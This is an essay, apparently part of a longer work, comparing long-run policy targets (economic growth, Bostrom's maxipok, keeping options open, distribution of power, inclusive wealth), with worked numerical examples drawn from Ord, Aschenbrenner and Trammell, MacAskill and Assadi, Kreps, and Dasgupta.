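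The entrepreneur Eli Dourado raised the problem of risk with the example of a policy that has a 50% chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilisation. The policy would raise expected wealth by 50% (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5), but Dourado assumed that Cowen would refuse it. Cowen agreed that extinction deserves special weight, though he didn't say how much, and said he would turn down a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy even at odds of 51 to 49. He acknowledged that the book has no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict, but argued that better institutions usually improve both.

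That may be true of most current policies. But once extinction needs a separate weight, growth is no longer the only target, and someone has to decide how much growth to give up for a given reduction in risk. This conflict also arises in real policy proposals, since Dourado's own list of ways to raise growth includes looser safety standards for new technologies.

### How much it matters to arrive sooner

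Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a way to compare growth with other ways of improving the future. Let v(t) be the value humanity achieves per year at time t. The total value of the future is the area under v(t) from now until τ, the year humanity's history ends. This assumes that value can be added up across time, which some moral theories deny.

Ord uses the word "advancement" for a change that makes every later stage of history arrive δt years earlier. Suppose that something outside our control, such as the death of the sun, fixes the final date. Then humanity skips δt years at today's level of value, v₀, and gets δt extra years at the final level, v_τ. The gain is about

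(v_τ − v₀) × δt.

The length of the future doesn't appear in this formula. If humanity ends through its own technology, an advancement may also bring the end forward. We would then lose δt years at today's level with no gain to offset them, so the change in value is about −v₀ × δt.

Ord compares advancements with three other idealised changes. In the table, v̄ is the average value per year over the whole future, γ is a number slightly above 1, and the final date stays fixed.

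| Change | What happens | Gain in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every later stage comes δt years sooner | (v_τ − v₀) × δt |
| Speed-up | History runs γ times as fast from now on | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain | Each year is better by a fixed amount δv | δv × τ |
| Enhancement | Each year is better by a factor of γ | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ |

Reducing the risk of an early catastrophe works like an enhancement, because it multiplies the expected value of the whole future. Suppose value soon rises from 1 unit a year to 100 and stays there for a million years, making the future worth about 100 million units. Reaching every stage a year sooner adds 99 units, while raising humanity's chance of survival by one part in a million adds 100. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. Bringing every stage forward by a full year might take something like the combined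 effort of everyone alive for a year.

This is compatible with Cowen's point about compounding. An economy that grows at 2% for a century ends up far richer than one that grows at 1%, but the gap lasts only if growth continues. Suppose physical limits stop growth once income reaches 7.2 times today's level. The faster economy gets there in 100 years and the slower one in 199, after which they are equally rich. If value is proportional to income, the slower economy's total loss equals the value of 56 years at the maximum income. That is less than 0.01% of the total value of a million-year future, but about 16% of the total for a 400-year future.

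The case for growth depends heavily on how long civilisation will last. Cowen told Wiblin that he expects it to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years, and that he doubts people will ever leave the galaxy. On that view, growing faster is worth a lot. But he accepted that his argument fails if civilisation is likely to end quite soon, because growth would have little time to compound. The argument is therefore strongest if the future is neither very short nor very long. Anyone who expects humanity to survive for millions of years should care much more about securing that survival than about speeding up growth.

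This conclusion would not hold if value itself kept growing exponentially until the end, because each year's advancement would then make every later year better by the same percentage, just as an enhancement does. Ord doubts that such growth can continue over very long periods, and physical limits make it hard to believe. The conclusion also might not hold if growth changed more than when things happen. A society that advances its defensive technologies or collective wisdom faster than its weapons may reduce the risk of catastrophe, and one that makes moral progress before its values become fixed may be better for as long as it lasts. Ord thinks attempts to advance progress would need effects like these to compete with reducing risk.

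A permanent speed-up would also be worth more than an advancement, but it is hard to be sure that one would never have happened without us. At least five parts of the world invented farming independently, so the first people to farm probably only made farming start earlier than it otherwise would have.

### Whether growth makes catastrophe more likely

If growth lowered the risk of catastrophe, a society could pursue both targets at once. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) gives two reasons why growth might do this, even though new technology can be dangerous.

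The first argument is that faster development means less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage lasts 100 years and carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of a catastrophe during that stage is about 18%. If society gets through it in 50 years, the chance falls to 9.5%. Even if hurrying raises the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total is only 14%. At 0.4%, however, the advantage disappears, because society takes the same steps forward and each is as dangerous as before. The argument therefore works when the danger comes from spending time with a technology, as with keeping nuclear weapons on alert, and fails when the danger comes from inventing and testing new technologies.

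The other reason concerns what people do with their wealth. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to rich people than to poor ones, while a richer future gives them more to lose. They should therefore be willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety. In the notation of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a recent version of the model sets the risk of extinction at any time to

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β,

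where C is consumption, x is the share of output that society doesn't devote to safety, and m̃, ε and β are constants. Suppose ε is 1 and β is 2. Doubling consumption doubles the risk, but moving 30% of output to safety multiplies it by 0.7² = 0.49 and almost exactly cancels the increase. If society moves 50%, the risk falls to half its original level.

Yearly risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, when a richer society spends more on safety. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality follows a similar path as countries develop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off in an early version of the model, where faster growth makes each year more dangerous for a while but shortens the dangerous period before people are rich enough to shift heavily to safety.

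According to the abstract of a later version, reproduced on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), total risk is typically lowest at a rate of technological growth that is above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and reduces total risk. This is a good reason to doubt that stopping growth would be safe, since a society that stopped today would keep its nuclear weapons and might never develop better protection against them. But the result also implies that growth can be too fast, and the best rate depends on how dangerous future technologies are, which nobody knows.

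In the 2020 version of the model, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies create much more danger and safety research quickly becomes less productive.

I think the model's biggest weakness is that it describes what a sensible planner would do, when no single planner runs the world. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a failure to coordinate could prevent the shift to safety. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, argues more forcefully that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they already are. The model therefore gives much stronger support to growth in a society that will spend the proceeds on safety than to growth among rivals who will spend them on arms.

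### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but a permanent global dictatorship could also be one.

The argument for maxipok begins with how much humanity could lose. If the future could be enormously valuable, then even a 1% risk of losing it is an expected loss of 1% of an enormous amount. Beckstead adds the practical points that people can reduce these risks even if they know very little about the distant future, and that markets and governments have few incentives to do so.

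*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, argues that the rule can nevertheless give bad advice. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money available. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing, the expected value of an action is P × K, and the difference between the action and the baseline is

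(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term, which they call existential impact, is the benefit from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the benefit from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Under Maxipok, people should consider only the first.

In their main example, advanced biological weapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and the world's governments consider forming a strong world government. It would reduce the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. Setting the value of the future without a world government to 1 gives Pb = 0.99, Px = 1, Kb = 1 and Kx = 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95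 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the governments should refuse, although under Maxipok they should accept.

To judge whether such a government would be a mistake, we need to estimate both the risk of extinction and the harm from losing freedom. In this example, if the risk of extinction were 10%, removing it would do twice as much good as the loss of freedom would do harm. At 5%, the two would balance.

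The same formula can show how much the future could be improved without making survival more likely. MacAskill's estimates, when rounded, are an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating all the remaining risk would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would add the same amount, 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02.

### Whether futures are all or nothing

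Maxipok would be safe to follow if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it held, a world government couldn't make the future 5% worse, because no such future would be possible, and the only way to do good would be to make the high-value futures more likely. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into these two groups.

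One argument for Dichotomy is that any society above a certain moral standard will keep improving until it is nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to listen to any argument that could change their mind. The resulting society could be anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted.

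MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to own as much of space as possible. Even very rich people might therefore never run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on doing good. People who do want to do good may be wrong about what it is and, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god.

Dichotomy might also be true if value has an upper limit that most surviving societies would nearly reach. A hundred billion happy and free people, living at peace on a restored Earth, may seem about as good as anything could be. This supports maxipok only if the limit is also high enough that we aren't already close to it. The argument is weaker for very bad futures, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times worse, even if a wonderful society ten times bigger would not be ten times better. If badness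 has no similar limit, bad futures can differ enormously from each other. Even a tiny chance of a vast hell could then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would be a separate reason to reject maxipok.

Another possibility is that the best use of resources produces thousands of times more value than almost any other likely use, so a society that doesn't find it achieves next to nothing. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic about this, and there is a little evidence on each side. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences might be vastly better than the rest. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasure.

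Even if this last idea is right, several groups might divide the world's resources between them. If one group with 30% of the resources uses them in the best way and the others waste theirs, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising that group's share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. I think this is their best argument, although it works better for a few large groups than for many small ones. With millions of independent groups, good and bad choices might average out, making the total hard for anyone to change.

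They also argue that someone who thinks Dichotomy has a 50% chance of being true should still expect some of an action's value to come from improving surviving futures, unless far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. These arguments assume that changes short of a catastrophe can last, which MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in could make possible this century.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, as the passage Beckstead quotes shows. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, so one hypothetical example about a world government doesn't refute it. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that is near-best overall must also be near-best at reducing existential risk. A defender of maxipok can reject that claim and still ask for a better rule that people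 can use.

They propose working instead on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This covers more of what matters, but it is harder to apply because people have to judge how much better one surviving society would be than another. An intermediate target was appealing because it avoided much of this. Maxipok also makes agreement easier. Rival governments can agree that nobody should release a plague that kills everyone, even if they would never agree on which values a world government should make permanent.

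Defenders could also adopt a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most permanent mistakes would reduce the future's value by more than 90%. Those mistakes would be existential catastrophes, so maxipok already implies that we should avoid them. The weaker version is more plausible than the strict one, but it still leads to the wrong answer about the strong world government, which would reduce the future's value by only 5%.

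I would keep the rule for most decisions but make an exception when the safety measure is permanent. Better surveillance for new diseases doesn't usually determine who governs the world in the long run, so its effect on risk is a good guide to its value. A permanent world government would determine that, so we should judge it by both terms of the formula.

### What each target leaves out

Economic growth doesn't measure who controls the wealth. Wiblin asked Cowen whether people in the 1930s and 1940s should have welcomed the Soviet Union's rapid growth under Stalin. Cowen said that it should have worried them but was clearly good on balance, because it helped the Soviets stop the Nazis and gave many Soviet citizens better lives. Wiblin replied that by 1949 the same growth had also helped produce a nuclear standoff whose outcome nobody then knew. The growth rate was the same whichever effect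 mattered most, so people needed other information to judge whether the growth was good. Cowen also admits that his theory gives little guidance on animals, which may be worse off in a richer world with more factory farms.

Maxipok leaves out most of the differences between futures in which humanity survives. Ord suggests that a future counts as an existential catastrophe only if it achieves about a tenth or less of its potential value. By that standard, a society that permanently settles for 15% of its potential has an OK outcome, and maxipok gives it no reason to aim for 80%.

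Even together, the two targets would miss some policies that could improve the long-run future. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties, including those on the rights of digital beings and the resources of space, should expire unless later governments renew them. Such clauses might not increase growth or prevent any catastrophe, but they would give later generations a chance to undo a bad settlement before it became permanent.

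## Keeping options open and improving collective decisions

Expiry clauses help a society correct its mistakes. Abundance and technology do not do that by themselves, because they extend what people can achieve without making them better at deciding what to achieve. MacAskill's essay for Forethought therefore adds five conditions that help a society steer:

- a wide variety of futures stays possible;
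- people are able and willing to reflect on their values;
- public deliberation lets better arguments win over time;
- decision procedures help people realise what they value;
- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

### What an open option is worth

Optionality, the range of futures that remain open to a society, is the condition economists have studied most closely. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considered people who choose a menu now and pick something from it later. Someone who books a restaurant on Monday for Friday may not know whether they will want fish or steak, so a restaurant that serves both is worth more than one that serves only their likely favourite.

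Kreps assumed that people never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding certain dishes to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. He proved that the choices of anyone who meets these conditions fit the formula

V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s).

Here M is the menu, s is a taste the person might turn out to have, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is the value of option x to someone with that taste. The menu's value is the value of its best option for each taste, averaged over the tastes. Turner and colleagues' measure of power averages over an AI agent's possible goals in the same way. The theorem doesn't determine the probabilities, because the same choices fit both a rare taste that matters a lot and a common taste that matters little.

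Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that planners make irreversible choices too readily if they use today's best estimates and ignore the chance of learning more. Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year. For example, a planner can delay building a dam in a wild valley by a year, but can't restore the valley once the dam is there.

Suppose a society can adopt one of two permanent charters. There is a 60% chance that its people will come to hold values by which charter A is worth 100 and charter B is worth 20, and a 40% chance that these figures will be reversed. Adopting A now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. Waiting a generation reduces the value of either charter by 5. If people know their values by then, they can pick the better charter and end up with 95. If they have learned nothing, they will still choose A, with an expected value of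 63. Economists call the difference of 32 between waiting with learning and waiting without it quasi-option value.

Waiting is not always right. If the chance of learning is ℓ, waiting is worth 63 + 32ℓ, which is more than 68 only when ℓ is above about 16%. If people can learn what a charter is like only by living under it, they learn nothing by waiting. Popper's piecemeal reformer would instead try the charter in one province first.

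### Options that nobody uses well

Like Turner and colleagues' measure, Kreps's formula assumes perfect choices, so adding an item can never make the menu worse. If we add charter C (permanent rule by one family, worth −100) to the example, the formula still gives the menu a value of 100, since nobody with decent values would pick C.

But a faction might impose C while the question is still open. If the chance of that is r, and people otherwise learn their values, waiting is worth 95 × (1 − r) − 105 × r = 95 − 200r. Adopting A immediately is better than waiting if r is above 13.5%. If people have only a 50% chance of learning anything, that threshold falls to about 6%.

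*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes a similar point about human extinction. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will contain more good than bad argue that we should keep civilisation going so that better-informed descendants can decide. The essay responds that the inhabitants of a future full of suffering would probably lack the power or motivation to stop and reconsider, so the option to change course exists mainly in futures already run by fairly well-meaning people. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents.

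Lukas Gloor, whom the essay also quotes, thinks option value still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later people will know more about the world. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical method, asked for a different title, since readers might conclude that keeping options open never works. His complaint is fair, because preventing a permanent dictatorship leaves options with people who could use them, which preventing extinction alone does not guarantee. The value of an open future depends on how well people reflect and decide.

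### Whether better arguments can win

Reflection should help because people's present values often rest on factual mistakes, contradict one another or overlook some cases. Talking to equals who disagree helps expose these problems. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that reflection can fail in several ways. People may not want to reflect, and those devoted to a faith or an ideology may think it wrong to consider an alternative. They may start from bad intuitions and reason carefully to a bad conclusion. Or they may accept an argument and do nothing, as many do with the case for vegetarianism. MacAskill thinks this last failure is the most likely.

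Public deliberation can also go wrong because persuasive arguments aren't always good ones. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) warns that AI could produce sophisticated arguments for false claims faster than people can check them. AI could also help people check facts, forecast and notice their errors, and MacAskill guesses that societies are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. He suggests an independent agency to rate AI models on whether their users end up with more accurate beliefs.

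In response to MacAskill's essay, Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and a rule that lets the better argument win is useless if nobody can agree which one that is. Philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem still reach different conclusions, so more reading and debate may not resolve the disagreement. Dai also doubts that most people have the mental capacity or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and suspects that many hold moral views partly for status, though few would admit it.

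Dai concludes that a viable viatopia seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical questions should be answered. The breakthrough would have to convince everyone. Without one, AI could make matters worse by becoming more persuasive about values but no more likely to be right about them. Developers can train a model to write correct code because they can test the code, but philosophy has no comparable test.

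The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies indirectly in *Can AI do philosophy?*, giving odds of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on their skill at reasoning, not on their conclusions, and the best systems would grade the next generation. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that developers build systems that reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust those systems on questions that nobody can check.

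Bentham's Bulldog admits that both plans could fail. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree, so grading them for skill would never settle which one is right. Methods that work for forecasting might not work for ethics, where the answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The grading plan also depends on philosophers being able to recognise good reasoning, which is part of what Dai doubts. Even if a system did find the right answers, people would still have to believe it, and Dai notes that AI systems could give different people very different answers.

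Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go further and give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their values in response to moral arguments. That would remove the need to persuade everyone of each answer, but people would have to agree on which systems to trust.

Dai's objection is strong against any plan that needs everyone to reach the same correct view, but weaker against a modest version of the condition. People who disagree about ethics can often agree that an argument uses a false statistic or contradicts itself, and a society that discards such arguments will make fewer mistakes even if it never agrees on a method. It will still have to handle disagreement about basic values through its decision-making procedures.

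### From opinions to decisions

Most democracies turn opinions into decisions badly. Under plurality voting, each person votes for one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If 40% of voters prefer candidate A, 35% prefer B and 25% prefer C, A wins even if the other 60% all think A is the worst choice. Under approval voting, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so A would lose if the supporters of B and C also voted for each other's candidate.

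Forethought lists ways to improve collective decisions that researchers have studied for decades but hardly any major institution uses, such as assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who hear evidence before they decide. A new procedure changes who holds power, so those who won under the old one have reason to resist the change. MacAskill therefore thinks the procedures people choose when they found an institution may matter for a very long time.

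A more accurate voting method would still carry out whatever voters want, wise or not, and would count only the people who can vote. Permanent decisions greatly affect future generations, who have no say in them, so a method that perfectly served present voters could still sacrifice future people's interests. More accurate voting therefore helps the long run only as far as voters care about other people, or rules protect those people.

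### The long reflection and meta-utopia

The long reflection relies mainly on deliberation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places this period of debate after humanity has reduced existential risk to a lasting low level and before it commits to any particular future. MacAskill now thinks it is a mistake to assume that this debate must take long, because advanced AI might do an enormous amount of thinking in a few years.

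During a long reflection, everyone has to avoid irreversible steps. A single group that sends ships to other stars could permanently claim the resources there, so somebody has to enforce the wait. But an authority strong enough to do that worldwide could also end the debate by imposing its own views. The reflection also has to reach good conclusions, and the delay will achieve nothing if the participants start with cruel values and spend a century refining them.

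In Robert Nozick's meta-utopia, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), many communities pursue their own visions of the good life and none may impose its vision on another, so people don't have to agree on a single vision. A community can be very strict as long as its members are free to leave. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill described a similar "morally exploratory world", in which the best societies should win out over time because people choose to live in them.

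That hope depends on why people move. They may go where wages are high and taxes low, and a community that exploits animals or leaves debts to future generations could attract more people because of it. Animals and future generations can't leave, children can't easily leave, and adults who grew up hearing about only one way of life may not know what else they could choose. Free exit also doesn't resolve decisions that the whole world has to make once, such as whether to settle other stars. And a meta-utopia needs an authority to keep borders open and stop one community from conquering the rest.

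### Stability against openness

Both designs thus need some rules that nobody can easily change. In their interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin pointed out to MacAskill that easier lock-in would help a society make an open-ended process permanent, but would also make it harder to stop someone from making a particular outcome permanent.

Wiblin compared viatopia to the founding of a country, where people who can't agree on the laws may still agree on a process for making them. One such process was MacAskill's example of the US Constitutional Convention, where about 40 people debated for three months. He uses "lock-out" for a lasting commitment that keeps later choices open. Examples include free speech protections and a commitment not to settle other star systems before 2100, which he suggests because no society yet knows how to divide them fairly.

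The Convention is an imperfect example of keeping options open, because the delegates also fixed some outcomes. A process can look open to its designers while preventing the changes that others most need. Enslaved people had no part in this one, and the delegates barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment until then. The country ended slavery only after a civil war. The delegates also provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so the smallest states still have as many senators as the largest.

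Expiry dates are one way to limit such mistakes. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought gives the more recent example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in the 1960s under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the US-led project. Negotiations for a permanent arrangement started after five years, and the new terms took effect four years later.

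A rule with an expiry date lapses unless enough people agree to renew it. This is useful for arrangements that people adopt in ignorance, such as the ownership of space, but dangerous for the protections that keep a society open. If free elections lapsed every 19 years, a government that expected to lose would only have to block their renewal. It therefore makes sense to give expiry dates to particular arrangements but not to the basic rights that allow people to revise them.

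### How widely to share power

One argument for concentrating power starts from the danger that some weapons may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post that frames its argument as a question, gives the example of an attacker who releases two pandemics at once to overwhelm a defence prepared for one. Mutual deterrence may restrain two governments, but it becomes less reliable as more groups acquire such weapons. Because AI could make these weapons cheap to design, the post concludes that a central authority would have to control advanced AI before it spread.

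It adds that most people might still live well. If AI creates enough wealth, a few powerful people who care only slightly about others could support everyone at little cost to themselves.

A commenter answers that powerful people also have an urge to dominate others, which is often stronger than their generosity. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and would lose it if they no longer posed any threat. North Korea's government can protect itself with nuclear weapons, but its citizens have no similar protection from it. This is a good objection to relying on generosity, but a much weaker argument for letting dangerous weapons spread, because a weapon that lets citizens resist a tyrant may also let one of them start a plague.

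MacAskill calls the case for concentrating power in a few actors "not an insane view" but rejects it. He told 80,000 Hours that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. People who fight their way to supreme power tend to be worse than average, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao were, and they no longer have equals who tell them they are wrong. Defenders of concentrated power could reply that past tyrants lived in fear of rivals and that a perfectly secure ruler might become kinder. But nobody has observed such a ruler, who would also have little practical reason to listen to anyone.

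If many people hold power, those with good values could also bargain with the rest. MacAskill's greatest worry about this arrangement is extortion. For example, someone might threaten to open the cruellest possible factory farm unless opponents of animal suffering paid them not to.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* combines both sides of the argument in one model. It assumes that most powerholders care little about distant resources in space. A few "bodhisattvas" would use those resources in the best way, and a few "rivals" want them for something incompatible. The value of the future is the number of bodhisattvas divided by the combined number of bodhisattvas and rivals. The model also includes "destroyers", any one of whom can reduce that value to zero.

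Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in a million is a destroyer. With N randomly chosen powerholders, the expected value is about

½ × (1 − 0.9998^N) × 0.999999^N.

The half is the bodhisattvas' average share, the bracketed term is the chance that at least one bodhisattva or rival is present, and the last term is the chance that no destroyer is present.

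| Powerholders | Value if destroyers can't act | Value if one destroyer can ruin everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

Forethought uses a range of guesses and puts the best number of powerholders at between 10,000 and a million, with the lower figure for the case that includes destroyers. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, because nobody knows how common any of these people are. The model also assumes that powerholders are a random sample of everyone alive. A group that seizes power together will usually have similar views, so the model makes small groups look better than they are. The overall pattern is more reliable. Going from one ruler to thousands of powerholders gains a lot, while going from thousands to millions gains little and could be dangerous if one person can destroy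 everything. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so, and expects the best number to be higher after also accounting for unfairness and the character of people who seize power.

The argument for concentration is about access to weapons, while MacAskill's is about who makes the large decisions. A society can restrict access to weapons without restricting who takes part in decisions, as democracies do when they keep nuclear weapons from private citizens but let them vote. The commenter's warning applies here, because whoever guards the weapons may stop respecting the votes. Dividing control among several guards reduces that risk. MacAskill prefers that a coalition of democracies, rather than a single country, develop very advanced AI, arguing that any one of them might turn authoritarian but five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance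 of turning authoritarian, there would be a 0.03% chance that all five would. The real figure would be higher, since whatever turned one of them authoritarian could easily affect the others.

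## Turning a good into something that can be measured

Rawls judged how well off people are by their primary goods, such as income and liberties. In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) objected that what matters is what goods do for the person who has them, and he called it a kind of fetishism to treat the goods themselves as an advantage. He gave the example of a disabled person who has the same income and liberties as everyone else. Rawls's measure treats this person as equally well off, even though they may be unable to get around without expensive help. Sen thought the problem went far beyond a few hard cases, because needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size.

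People's reports of how satisfied they are can hide deprivation. Someone who can't leave the house may report as much satisfaction as anyone else because they have a sunny temperament or low expectations. Sen therefore proposed looking at "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, eat properly, find clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, his later work often cited Adam Smith's point that a country's wealth and customs affect which goods its people regard as necessities. Taking part in social life can require more possessions in a rich country than in a poor one.

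Societies also differ in what they can do with the same means. Suppose two countries each produce $20,000 per person, but the first has to spend $5,000 of it on sea walls and winter heating that the second doesn't need. The second country has a third more to spend on everything else, although income per person is the same in both.

Societal primary goods looked like a good target because they are means, and people can often agree on means without agreeing on ends. Sen's proposal makes agreement harder, because once we measure what a society can do, somebody has to decide which abilities count. Sen limited his list to basic abilities that nearly any aim requires, and accepted that their relative weights would depend on the culture. Such a list can show whether a country is escaping poverty, but not whether it could avoid a war.

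The best-known index to draw on this approach is the Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme launched in 1990. It combines health, education and income into one number, which raises problems of its own. Because the index includes life expectancy, a country with poor health for its level of income scores lower than its income alone would suggest.

### Abundance

To measure material abundance, someone has to define it, choose indicators, collect data and check that the indicators track it. Even defining it is difficult, because abundance could mean a high average income or that nobody lacks what they need. If nine people earn 10 each and a tenth person earns 910, their average income is 100, the same as in a group where everyone earns 100. But if 100 is enough to meet a person's needs and 10 is not, everyone has what they need only in the second group.

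*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes the most recent official set of indicators, 31 in total. The UN Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025, after member states asked for a small set of measures to complement GDP. For living standards, the report uses household disposable income per person, which is closer than GDP to what people can spend. It also includes measures of poverty, income inequality and the share of wealth that the richest 1% own.

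Data on household disposable income is hard to collect, and only 70 to 80 countries have reported it to the UN's statisticians. The figures also leave out public services, so a country that funds hospitals through taxes looks poorer than one where patients pay the same amount themselves.

One way to check an indicator is to see whether it rises and falls with the benefits the good should bring. The expert group credits economic growth with helping to lengthen lives, reduce infant deaths and keep children in school. But in Northern America, healthy life expectancy stagnated in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, while GDP per person grew strongly over the two decades to 2020. An indicator that tracks a good well in poor countries can therefore track it badly in rich ones.

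Income is also a poor measure of what a society passes on. A country can raise this year's GDP by cutting down its forests and selling the timber, because GDP includes the sale but not the loss of the trees. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom the World Bank quotes in the 2024 edition of *The Changing Wealth of Nations*, compares this to a football team counting the goals it scores but not those it concedes.

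### Inclusive wealth

Dasgupta and other economists therefore measure stocks instead of income. Inclusive wealth is the total value of a society's produced capital (such as roads and machines), human capital (such as health and skills) and natural capital (such as forests, fisheries and minerals). If Kᵢ is the amount of stock i and pᵢ is its shadow price, then inclusive wealth is

W = Σ pᵢ × Kᵢ.

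A shadow price is the amount by which one more unit of a stock would raise wellbeing over time. It can be very different from the market price, which is often zero for things like clean air. To define it, let V(t) be wellbeing from time t onwards:

V(t) = ∫ U(s) × e^(−δ(s − t)) ds, from s = t to infinity.

Here U(s) is the total wellbeing of the people alive at time s, and δ is the discount rate on wellbeing, which Cowen would set close to zero. The stocks a society has at time t affect what it can produce and enjoy afterwards, so V depends on them. The shadow price of stock i is pᵢ = ∂V/∂Kᵢ.

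Now suppose that the population is fixed and that the stocks capture everything that affects future wellbeing. By the chain rule,

dV/dt = Σ pᵢ × dKᵢ/dt.

Wellbeing over time rises if and only if the changes in the stocks, each multiplied by its shadow price, add up to more than zero. Dasgupta recounts in the preface to the UN Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* that he and Karl-Göran Mäler proved this in 2000, and that Kenneth Arrow and colleagues applied it in 2012 to Brazil, China, India, the United States and Venezuela. The result holds even if a society uses its stocks badly, as long as the shadow prices reflect how it will actually use them.

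Suppose a country gains 10 units of machinery with a shadow price of 1 and one unit of skills with a shadow price of 2, but loses 5 units of forest with a shadow price of 3. Its inclusive wealth changes by 10 + 2 − 15 = −3, so it is living at the expense of its future, even if its GDP went up. If the shadow price of forest were below 2.4, the change would be positive and we would reach the opposite conclusion.

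When the population grows, economists usually look at wealth per person instead. That requires further assumptions, for example about whether a larger population with the same average wellbeing is better.

In lectures in the early 1990s, the economist Robert Solow argued that we owe later generations a general capacity to create wellbeing rather than any particular resource, because we don't know what they will want or what technology they will have. On this view, the total matters and not each separate stock, so this generation may use up its copper if it leaves something equally useful in return. Solow made an exception for irreplaceable things, such as Yosemite, that people want to preserve for their own sake.

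This is close to MacAskill's argument for societal primary goods. It makes inclusive wealth the closest existing measure of what a society passes on for purposes it can't foresee.

### What the prices take for granted

However, calculating a shadow price requires a forecast and a view of what is valuable. Solow's argument starts from our ignorance of future tastes, but the formula for V contains U, which has to describe those tastes.

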